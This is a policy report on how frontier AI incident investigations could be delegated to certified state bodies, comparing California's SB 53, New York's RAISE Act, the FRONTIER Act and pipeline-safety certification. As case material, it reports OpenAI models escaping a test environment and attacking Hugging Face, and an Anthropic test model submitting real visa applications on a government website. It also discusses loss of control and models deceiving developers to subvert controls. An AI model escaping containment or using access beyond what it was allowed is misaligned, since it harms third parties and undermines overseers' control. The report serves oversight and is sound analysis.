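# Delegating frontier AI incident investigation to certified state or national bodies

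## What it means to delegate an AI incident investigation

Delegating an AI incident investigation means that a central regulator with power over the case lets a state or national authority find out what happened. The central regulator may be a federal agency, a European institution or an international organisation. It first checks whether the other authority is fit for the work and, if so, certifies it. It then leaves some cases to the certified body and evaluates that body periodically. It keeps the power to take over a case, or to suspend or withdraw the certification. Regulators of pipelines, workplace safety, nuclear materials, aviation and data protection have run programmes with at least some of these parts. No known AI law or bill contains all of them.

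The incidents at issue involve frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US laws and bills use the term "critical safety incident" for events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, or catastrophic harm, but each defines it differently.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. Police, engineers, private researchers, state attorneys general and senators all took part in what followed, though not all in the same role.

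### Four tasks that share one name

People use "investigation" loosely for four jobs: receiving a report, containing the harm, finding the cause and punishing a breach.

A report is only a notice, and whoever files it may know almost nothing yet. Booth recounts that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns against deadlines that assume a finished analysis, which risk producing premature and unreliable reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes how US cybersecurity rules for federal agencies already account for this. The rules set a one-hour deadline for notice and put root-cause analysis at the end of the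 process, so that response teams hear sooner.

Containment, the urgent part of the response, means shutting off access, limiting the damage and getting systems running again. The developer's own staff usually lead it. The Frontier Model Forum counts consultants who help with root-cause analysis as part of this response, which is understandable, since the same engineers often do both jobs. But a team can close a breach without understanding its root cause, which it needs to know to prevent another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* records that the company first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

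Finding the cause takes longer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and examined this incident, wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root cause. Such a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still at an early stage in AI safety.

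Within weeks, OpenAI faced possible punishment. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts from other states wrote to the company that it may have violated state and federal law. They listed eleven categories of material to preserve, warned of sanctions if evidence disappeared, and demanded that the company stop the kind of test that had gone wrong.

A law that delegates "investigation" without saying which of these jobs it means will cause trouble, because an office that can log a report within an hour may have no one who can read a training record.

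### Safety investigation and enforcement investigation

A safety investigation is meant to find the causes of an event so that it does not recur. An enforcement investigation determines whether someone broke the law, and it can end in penalties. Both rely on much the same evidence, including logs, internal messages and the recollections of the engineers who were on shift. But those engineers expect different consequences for talking, depending on which kind of investigation it is.

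*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It found that systems that try to serve both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. A voluntary scheme meant for learning does not work if the people who should use it fear a fine. This finding concerns reporting, but it probably also applies to investigation, since someone too worried to file a report is unlikely to speak freely in an interview with the agency that issues the fines.

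Aviation assigns regulation and investigation to separate institutions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and makes recommendations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI models in use, gives the usual reason for the separation: without it, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

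Another reason, which matters more for delegation, is that the regulator may have contributed to the incident. After the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington, the NTSB recommended, among other things, that the FAA mandate ADS-B In, a collision-warning technology. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to two House committees that a pending bill would leave this and many other recommendations unimplemented. An investigator inside the FAA would have found it harder to write that letter. The letter also shows a drawback of independence, since the board could only complain.

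An AI regulator that certifies its own investigators has a version of this conflict. If the regulator had approved the safety plan for a model that later failed, the investigators would have to examine the decisions of the authority that can withdraw their certification.

### Four ways to divide the work

The table gives a simplified view of the main arrangements for deciding who does each task. Real statutes add exceptions to every cell.

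| Arrangement | Who opens the case | Who holds the evidence | Whose finding stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre investigates everything | Central regulator | Central regulator | Central regulator's |
| Certified bodies investigate, the centre supervises | Certified body, except in reserved cases | Certified body, with access for the centre | Certified body's, unless the centre steps in |
| Concurrent jurisdiction: both may act | Either, or both | Each keeps what it gathers, unless they agree to share | Possibly both, unless the law ranks them |
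| Each acts alone under its own law | Each authority, for its own purposes | Each keeps its own | Each one's, within its own law only |

Central investigation is the easiest model to understand. US transportation comes close to it. In a budget submission, the NTSB counts more than 1,000 domestic accidents and incidents whose investigations it leads or supports. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, with developers notifying a government agency that then helps to amend their security and safety procedures. A central agency holds all the files but also has the whole backlog, which grows when reporting is mandatory. Between 2016 and 2021, the US road-safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. It then ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, and from July 2021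 to May 2023 it recorded 522, according to Dixon and Frase. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because recording a crash is much less work than investigating one, but someone still has to decide which of the 522 to examine more closely.

Supervised delegation, which the rest of the report examines, spreads that load. The column on evidence deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if one state's investigators hold the transcripts from an incident and another state's hold those from a similar one, a shared cause may go unnoticed until someone reads both sets. Giving the centre a written right of access before any incident happens would help considerably.

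Under concurrent jurisdiction, a second body can investigate if the first is slow or timid. But the developer faces two demands for the same logs and two rounds of interviews, and the public may get two accounts of the cause. Agreements about which body goes first can reduce these problems, though they also move the arrangement closer to delegation.

Different bodies acted more or less separately in the summer of 2026. The attorneys general pointed to consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. A nonprofit group sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the same events the next day (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). None of these bodies was responsible for establishing the technical cause for everyone else.

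Delegation also gives a central regulator no power to stop states from acting separately under their own laws, because the regulator can withdraw only the authority it granted. A state attorney general needs no certificate to enforce the state's consumer law, and keeps that authority even if a federal agency withdraws a certificate. Only preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could take it away.

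### Certified public bodies and licensed private auditors

Some proposals would have government license private auditors, often called independent verification organisations, to assess developers' safety practices. Licensing resembles certification in that both involve criteria, an approval and the threat of losing it. But a certified body is a public authority, and a well-drafted statute would let it order a developer to hand over records. A licence shows that an auditor is competent but does not by itself oblige developers to give it access.

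OpenAI's internal findings on the Hugging Face attack and the reports of two independent research organisations came out on the same day in August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) named the two organisations as METR and Redwood. Citing The New York Times, the letter said that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data from only a single week of the operation and limited other access. The researchers were unlicensed and worked by consent, so the case doesn't show how a licensed auditor would fare. But a licence without the power to compel evidence would have left them in much the same position.

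The EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate incidents themselves but does not specifically require providers of AI *systems* to report what they find, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The accompanying Code of Practice asks for more structured reporting from providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Governments and private auditors can investigate incidents together. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that in July a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration to open an independent investigation with the support of independent auditors. The government would lead the inquiry, and the auditors would contribute their expertise.

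### A tree of investigators: the 2019 proposal

The idea of delegating digital investigations to local bodies predates the current generation of AI. In *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, Fiebig (2019) wrote about ordinary computer security, where companies kept falling victim to attacks that known precautions would have stopped. Aviation once had a similar problem, and according to Fiebig it improved because the public investigation of each avoidable crash led to a new rule.

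Aviation's system is hard to copy directly because it assigns investigations by location. The country where a plane comes down normally investigates. If it cannot, it may hand the case to another country connected to the flight, as happened after flight MH17 was destroyed over Ukraine. But a computer connected to the internet, Fiebig observes, "is basically everywhere". Companies can also choose a lenient jurisdiction, and Fiebig gives the example of Facebook choosing Ireland for its European subsidiary. There are also far more security incidents than air accidents, too many for a single national agency in each country to handle.

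The proposed system is a tree of authorities. National computer security incident response teams, which mostly help organisations recover from attacks, would gain legal power to find root causes. Teams for particular sectors would sit below them and regional bodies above them, with a new international organisation under the United Nations at the root. Each case would go to the "most covering node", in practice the lowest authority whose territory and sector cover the whole incident. A Dutch farming business would deal with the Dutch team for its sector, which could ask to pass the case to the national centre. A company active in several sectors and EU countries would deal with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A case that reached beyond the EU would go to the international organisation, which would also turn findings sent up from the lower levels into a common rulebook.

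The proposal differs sharply from aviation in letting investigators also impose fines. Fiebig softens this by sparing a company whose failure no existing rule covered; the failure leads to a new rule instead. Fines start small and double with each later violation. Companies still have an incentive to keep quiet, however, because the body investigating them can fine them for breaking a known rule.

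The tree is an awkward fit for frontier AI. Senator Blumenthal's office refers to nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. If those posts count as part of the Hugging Face incident, it touches both the United States and Germany, and the rule sends it directly to the root, bypassing every national investigator. This could happen often, because frontier models have users and targets in many countries. The proposal also moves a case from ENISA to the root whenever the affected organisation contests the investigation, which gives the company under investigation a way to change investigators. And although Fiebig wants "responsible and capable actors" at the lower levels, the paper contains no test of capability and no schedule for checking it, so certification and periodic evaluation would have to provide them.

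In the years that followed, the United States mainly added reporting duties. Dixon and Frase record that a 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, and that banking regulators set a 36-hour limit. The federal government also launched a cyber review board, but OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) found that the review-board model had attracted little interest in the debate over AI.

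### One national agency: CSET's 2024 proposal

Dixon and Frase took up that model in a March 2024 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the brief concerns reporting. They want to combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of cases outside the mandate, and reports from the public. They also propose an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. Developers would have to build systems that support these investigations, and they cite flight recorders as a model for automatic data collection.

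In the CSET brief, "federated" means that agencies and other organisations adapt a central framework of minimum requirements, not that states investigate. CSET is wary of leaving things to states and cites healthcare as evidence. States there adopted a common list of serious medical events in different ways, which made a usable national dataset very hard to assemble. Any plan with fifty investigators risks the same problem, but the problem was inconsistent formats and definitions, and a central regulator can make common ones a condition of certification.

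The reporting half of the proposal has progressed further than the agency. By December 2025 several research and policy groups supported a national AI incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incident readiness and response.

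Independent investigation of AI incidents gained advocates after the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported experts' calls for a new federal investigative agency. Ten days later, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended mandatory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. California officials had said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but the EU does not require independent external investigation.

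The Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, has drafted an incident investigation framework for a Utah state office, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Utah could try the framework without waiting for a federal agency to be created.

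## Who may investigate a frontier AI incident in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress was still working on its own version in late November 2026. Drafters have focused mostly on getting reports filed. The official who receives a report can usually read it and pass it on, and an attorney general can sue a developer who failed to file. The power to investigate why a model behaved as it did mostly has to come from outside these laws.

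### California: an office that reads and forwards

California's SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Under the law's incident section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include a cause, which is reasonable for an early notice, but the section does not require the developer to report one later either. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to.

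The office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. The office or the state attorney general may then send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. No clause in the section lets the office demand logs, interview engineers or inspect a model, so "review" seems to mean reading what the company chose to write.

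Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office's annual summaries, which start in 2027, give only anonymised and aggregated information. A researcher who suspected that two companies had suffered the same failure would have little information to check this with. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 as enacted, but penalising a company for breaking the law's rules, such as the duty to report, doesn't explain the incident.

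Many alarming events never reach the office. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only when death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California officials put the attack on Hugging Face below the law's threshold, probably because the models that carried it out injured nobody.

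In October, Anthropic disclosed another case, which Hoefer describes. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Because nobody was injured, SB 53 probably would not have required a report in this case either. Yet an investigator would most like to study this kind of incident, because it was harmless but the same behaviour on a different website might not be.

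### How California can defer to Washington

SB 53 lets California defer to federal incident-reporting standards. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it does. If the developer breaks the federal standard after making that declaration, it violates California law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the criteria.

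This arrangement works much like certification. California sets criteria, checks the federal standard against them, relies on the standard if it qualifies, and stops relying on it if it no longer does. But California would be approving a standard, not an organization that can investigate incidents. The state might also not learn of incidents at all, because the federal standard does not have to require that reports go to California. A careful state would ask for copies of the reports before making the designation.

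Oddly, even guidance can qualify. California could designate the voluntary incident practices that three federal agencies published in October, or a later version of them, if they contained reporting standards as strict as its own. A company that chose to comply through those practices would then face state penalties for departing from them, even though the federal government calls them voluntary.

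### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The announcement also described a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and publish annual reports. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

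An office that assesses developers is a more natural place for an investigator than a disaster agency, because its staff would know the company, its documents and some of its people before an incident. However, assessing a company's safety practices is a different job from reconstructing an incident.

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, only weeks before the first big federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups these three state laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds signs of a consensus around safety frameworks, which are developers' documents explaining how they manage severe risks. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable for regulating a model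 before release but weaker after an incident, when someone has to establish what the company did and the published framework shows only what it promised to do.

### The federal drafts of June 2026

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It had titles on school curricula and data-centre cooling as well as frontier safety. Its most important feature for incidents may have been funding for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body. The draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, up from an appropriation of $15 million. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, according to a question-and-answer document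 from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

Much of the work that the draft Great American AI Act lists for CAISI is testing-laboratory work, such as evaluating systems, developing voluntary standards and analysing auditors' reports. People who can do this work could probably learn to investigate incidents, but they would need access to a company's internal records, and the draft describes some of CAISI's analysis as relying on public or voluntarily provided information.

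The draft also defined a critical safety incident very broadly. Besides loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights, it included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase covers any case in which a user persuades a chatbot to ignore one of its refusal rules, which happens very often. An investigating office using that definition would need a way to screen out most of the reports it received.

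On June 25, Representative Moran introduced a narrower bill in the House, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Local coverage includes KTBB's *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill*. Requiring developers to report capabilities reveals problems earlier than requiring them to report only incidents. It also leaves investigators less to reconstruct, since there may not have been an incident yet.

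### What happens to a report under the FRONTIER Act

In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of their June draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925. It is the most developed federal text on incidents.

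The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports. A developer would have to file within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it could not postpone the deadline by taking a long time to confirm its suspicions. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

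The duty applies to every developer that has trained a model above the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. It covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control has no such minimum, so the Hugging Face attack would have a good chance of qualifying under the FRONTIER Act, although it fell below California's threshold. It is less clear whether the visa applications would qualify, because the bill never defines "loss of control".

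The Under Secretary's duties after an incident is reported resemble those in California. The Under Secretary must review each developer's report, may review reports from the public, and from 2028 must send Congress and the president an annual account with anonymised and aggregated information. The incident provisions contain no power to open an investigation. The Under Secretary could require extra information in incident reports, but only through a regulation that applies to reports generally, which would be a slow way to get information from a single company.

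A private auditor would carry out the nearest thing to an investigation. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their safety practices on a continuing basis. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment. The auditor is entitled to access systems, staff and unredacted records as far as the assessment reasonably requires, and must disclose any material limit on that access. The Under Secretary can then ask for the full report and the material behind it.

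These are serious powers, and METR and Redwood had nothing like them when they examined the Hugging Face attack. But the route has three weaknesses as a way to investigate incidents.

It covers only very large developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A smaller laboratory that lost its model weights would have to report the loss, but no one could order an IVO to investigate how it happened.

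An IVO judges whether a company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate, which is also slightly different from investigating an incident. The bill allows extra assessments to monitor significant changes in risk. An IVO could satisfy these provisions by reporting that the company's new safeguards are adequate, without establishing why the old ones failed, although a good auditor would surely look for the cause.

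An IVO that investigates an incident may have its own reputation and licence at stake. The bill does not require a new IVO after an incident, so the one that approved a company's safeguards in March could be assessing their failure in June. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The threat of revocation strongly encourages IVOs to audit carefully beforehand, but it gives them little reason to be candid after an incident. The Under Secretary has to write conflict-of-interest rules anyway, and these could require a different IVO after an incident.

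The table compares the main texts on what follows a report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief |
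| What officials may do next | Review and forward reports | Assess large developers and publish annual reports | Review reports; order an IVO assessment of a very large developer |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

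### The opt-in for state attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act gives states a role through their attorneys general. An attorney general who opts in receives the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary. Through a similar opt-in, attorneys general can receive IVO assessment reports and any violations that IVOs refer for enforcement. Opting in also lets an attorney general sue a developer that breaks the bill's reporting and transparency rules, seeking penalties and an injunction requiring compliance.

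Since each day counts separately, a report that arrives thirty days late could cost a company up to $30 million. The rules also require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A state attorney general could therefore sue a company for a botched response that broke its own framework, as well as for a missing report. To prove that the company broke its framework, the attorney general would have to find out a good deal about what happened.

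Suppose a developer loses control of a model and tells nobody, and an opted-in state attorney general learns of it from the press. The state attorney general must send the US Attorney General and the Under Secretary a notice and a copy of the complaint before suing, or at the time of filing if earlier notice isn't feasible. The US Attorney General may then join the case and appeal the result. If the US Attorney General brings a separate suit over the same violations, a court must pause the state's suit while the federal one is pending. The pause ends if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. If the federal government sues first, state attorneys general can't sue the same defendant over those violations while that case is pending.

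This is concurrent jurisdiction with federal priority. It reasonably spares a company from fighting the same claim in two courts, but it also lets a federal government that dislikes a state's case take over by filing its own, and a weak federal settlement might leave the state with nothing to pursue. A cross-reference in the incident section also needs attention. The clause that blocks later state suits refers to a federal action under a paragraph that authorises state actions. The matching clause on IVOs has the correct reference, so this looks like a mistake, but a defendant facing a large penalty would have a reason to argue about it.

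The FRONTIER Act sets no test of competence for an attorney general who opts in, so opting in seems to be at most a weak form of certification. The Under Secretary may write regulations on the form, manner and procedures of opting in, including secure transmission of the reports, so an office with no safe way to receive them might conceivably have to wait. Otherwise, the bill has no standard for technical staff, no evaluation after the first year or the fifth, and no procedure for removing an attorney general who handles reports badly.

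Getting a licence is much harder for a private IVO, which must submit a plan with its methods, proposed subcontractors and staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. A licence can be revoked if technological change has made the IVO's methods obsolete. These provisions contain most of what a certification scheme for investigators would need, but they apply to private auditors.

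The difference is reasonable because the opt-in lets an attorney general, who is a public law officer, ask a court to enforce a federal statute. A judge will examine the case, so a federal official has less need to vet the attorney general first. It would also be awkward for the Commerce Department to decide which state attorneys general were competent to see the reports it receives. This reasoning doesn't apply if the job changes from proving that a report was late to working out why a model escaped its test environment, because a court can't easily make up for an investigator who doesn't understand a training log.

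The opt-in also leaves the most useful evidence with federal officials. The FRONTIER Act expressly gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to unredacted assessment reports and supporting material, while developers send opted-in state attorneys general redacted copies. A state attorney general who thinks a redaction goes too far can ask for a review by the Under Secretary, who has 30 days to decide. This caution is understandable, because if all fifty state offices held details of how someone stole a model's weights, those details could be stolen from any of them. Certification could ease the problem by giving fuller access to the few offices that had shown they could protect the information.

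### Preemption from June to November

How much a state can do on its own depends on federal preemption, and the federal proposals have changed more on that issue than on any other.

The June draft would have displaced for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in a question-and-answer document, described the draft as federalising SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

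The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the preemption to new substantive state obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Some critics of the June draft were pleased, and Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption in an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases. But the change gave states little room on incident investigation. The bill still preempted incident reporting obligations and dropped the three-year limit, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* named the same three state laws as the clause's targets. States might argue that the word "new" spares existing duties, but the summary suggests otherwise.

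The bill would also preempt some state reporting requirements without replacing them. Its preemption clause covers reports to a state about any "material failure of a safety mitigation", and about other events in a model's development or release that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm. Neither category appears in the bill's definition of a critical safety incident. The June draft had included failures of risk mitigation in that definition; the July bill dropped them but kept the equivalent category in the preemption clause. If a safeguard failed in testing and a second one caught the problem, the FRONTIER Act might not require the developer to file an incident report with anyone, and a state could not pass a law to require one.

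That would be a real loss, since near misses offer lessons with little harm. The bill reduces the loss a little by requiring large developers to send the Under Secretary regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries might mention a near miss, but they don't have to describe what happened.

The auditing part of the clause could cause state investigators even more trouble. It covers assessment or evaluation, "by a person other than its developer", of work on a model that relates to managing catastrophic risk. It expressly includes requirements to provide access to model weights, training data or source code for that purpose. If a state created an incident investigation office with the right to demand training records after a loss of control, a developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act displaces that right. The state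 would answer that the clause concerns private auditors, as its heading on third-party auditing suggests. It is hard to be confident about who would win, and the dispute could take up a new office's first investigation.

The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. Had the bill been in force, the attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could probably still have invoked consumer-protection and privacy statutes. But it might block a new state law written specifically for AI incidents by people who had thought about how to investigate a model. Keeping only the broad, older laws seems backwards if the aim is competent investigation.

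The case for preemption is still fair. With a single federal report, a company wouldn't have to work out which of several deadlines and definitions apply while responding to an incident. It would also avoid inconsistent state reports, which are hard to combine, as CSET found in healthcare. Opted-in states would get copies. But states could share a form and a definition and still be allowed to ask further questions, and the FRONTIER Act gives the federal government no clear duty to ask them.

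The Hugging Face attack gave the bill some momentum. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill, and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

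Senators were also negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This draft, too, would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported on September 14 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies called for a strong federal floor that leaves states free to add further rules, in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

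On November 19, House members from both parties backed that position when Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reporting. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under such a floor, California could keep SB 53, and Utah could enact the investigation framework that the Aspen Policy Academy drafted for it.

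Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on the same day, and Targeted News Service carried her announcement that the full bill text would follow. The SAFE AI Act was also unfinished, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs quoted Beyer as still seeking advice on its wording. The wording matters because a promise to let states adopt stronger protections could cover only stricter safety rules, or it could also cover a state office that investigates incidents and compels evidence.

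A federal floor would make California's equivalence clause much more useful. If Congress adopted a 72-hour reporting deadline and a definition of an incident at least as broad as California's, the Office of Emergency Services could designate the federal rule, and developers could file one report to satisfy both governments. California could then focus on incidents that the federal office neglected. It would still need an investigator and the legal power to use one, because SB 53's incident section provides neither.

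A floor would also fall short of delegation, because it would leave states free to act under their own laws, each at its own expense and with whatever expertise it could hire. Neither SB 53's incident section nor the July FRONTIER Act has a procedure for a federal official to determine that a state office is competent to investigate, hand it a case and rely on its findings. The simplest place to add one would be next to the IVO licensing rules, under which an applicant already provides its methods, its staff's qualifications and proof of its independence.

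## How a state body is certified to investigate

Three older US programmes, for pipelines, workplace safety and radioactive materials, have the kind of procedure that the FRONTIER Act lacks. In each, a federal agency judges whether a state can run a whole safety programme, which includes rules, inspections and penalties as well as accident investigations. An AI certificate would be narrower, so only some of the older criteria apply.

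Congress can't order states to take part, because the Constitution bars it from forcing them to run a federal programme. Lawyers call this limit the anti-commandeering doctrine. *Federalism & Algorithms* (Rubenstein, 2025) describes the two usual ways to persuade states. Congress can pay them to join, or it can displace their laws unless they join, which is called conditional preemption. The pipeline programme uses some of both.

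### Pipelines: a statement every year

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the U.S. Department of Transportation, oversees pipeline safety. Every state except Alaska and Hawaii takes part in its programme, and states inspect more than 85% of the infrastructure under its authority, according to *Senate Report 119-102*.

Under section 60105 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a state is certified to regulate the safety of pipelines within its borders by submitting a statement each year. The section doesn't require a hearing or a formal finding of competence before the state is certified. The Secretary of Transportation generally may not set or enforce safety standards for those pipelines to the extent that the certified state authority regulates them. The Secretary can reject a certification if the state isn't enforcing the standards satisfactorily in the Secretary's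 judgment, but must offer a hearing, at which the state has the burden of proof.

The state must make nine declarations, most of them about its law. It must have jurisdiction over the pipelines and must have adopted the federal standards, or be taking steps to adopt any issued in the previous 120 days. It must be able to require records, seek injunctions and impose civil penalties much like the federal ones. Its inspectors must be state employees who meet federal qualifications.

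In December 2020, Congress added requirements that a state declare it can judge whether certain operators' plans and manuals are adequate, and that it has enough inspectors. A federal tool helps calculate how many inspectors the state needs, using factors such as the miles of pipeline in the state, how much of it is cast iron or bare steel, and the age of the gas distribution system.

The state submits a yearly report with its declarations, listing the companies it oversees, the inspections it made, and every reported accident that killed someone, put someone in hospital or caused losses above a set amount. For each accident, the state summarises its own investigation of the cause. This is the only part of the certification that deals directly with investigating accidents, and it covers only past ones. A new applicant need only report the information it has at the time, so it can be certified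 without ever having found the cause of an accident.

A state's certification doesn't cover federal standards issued after it. Federal officials enforce a new standard until the state adopts it and certifies again. An AI programme would probably need a similar rule, since Congress already changed its draft definition of a critical safety incident between June and July 2026. But the central regulator would then need its own investigators to enforce new standards until states certified again.

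### Inspecting without enforcing

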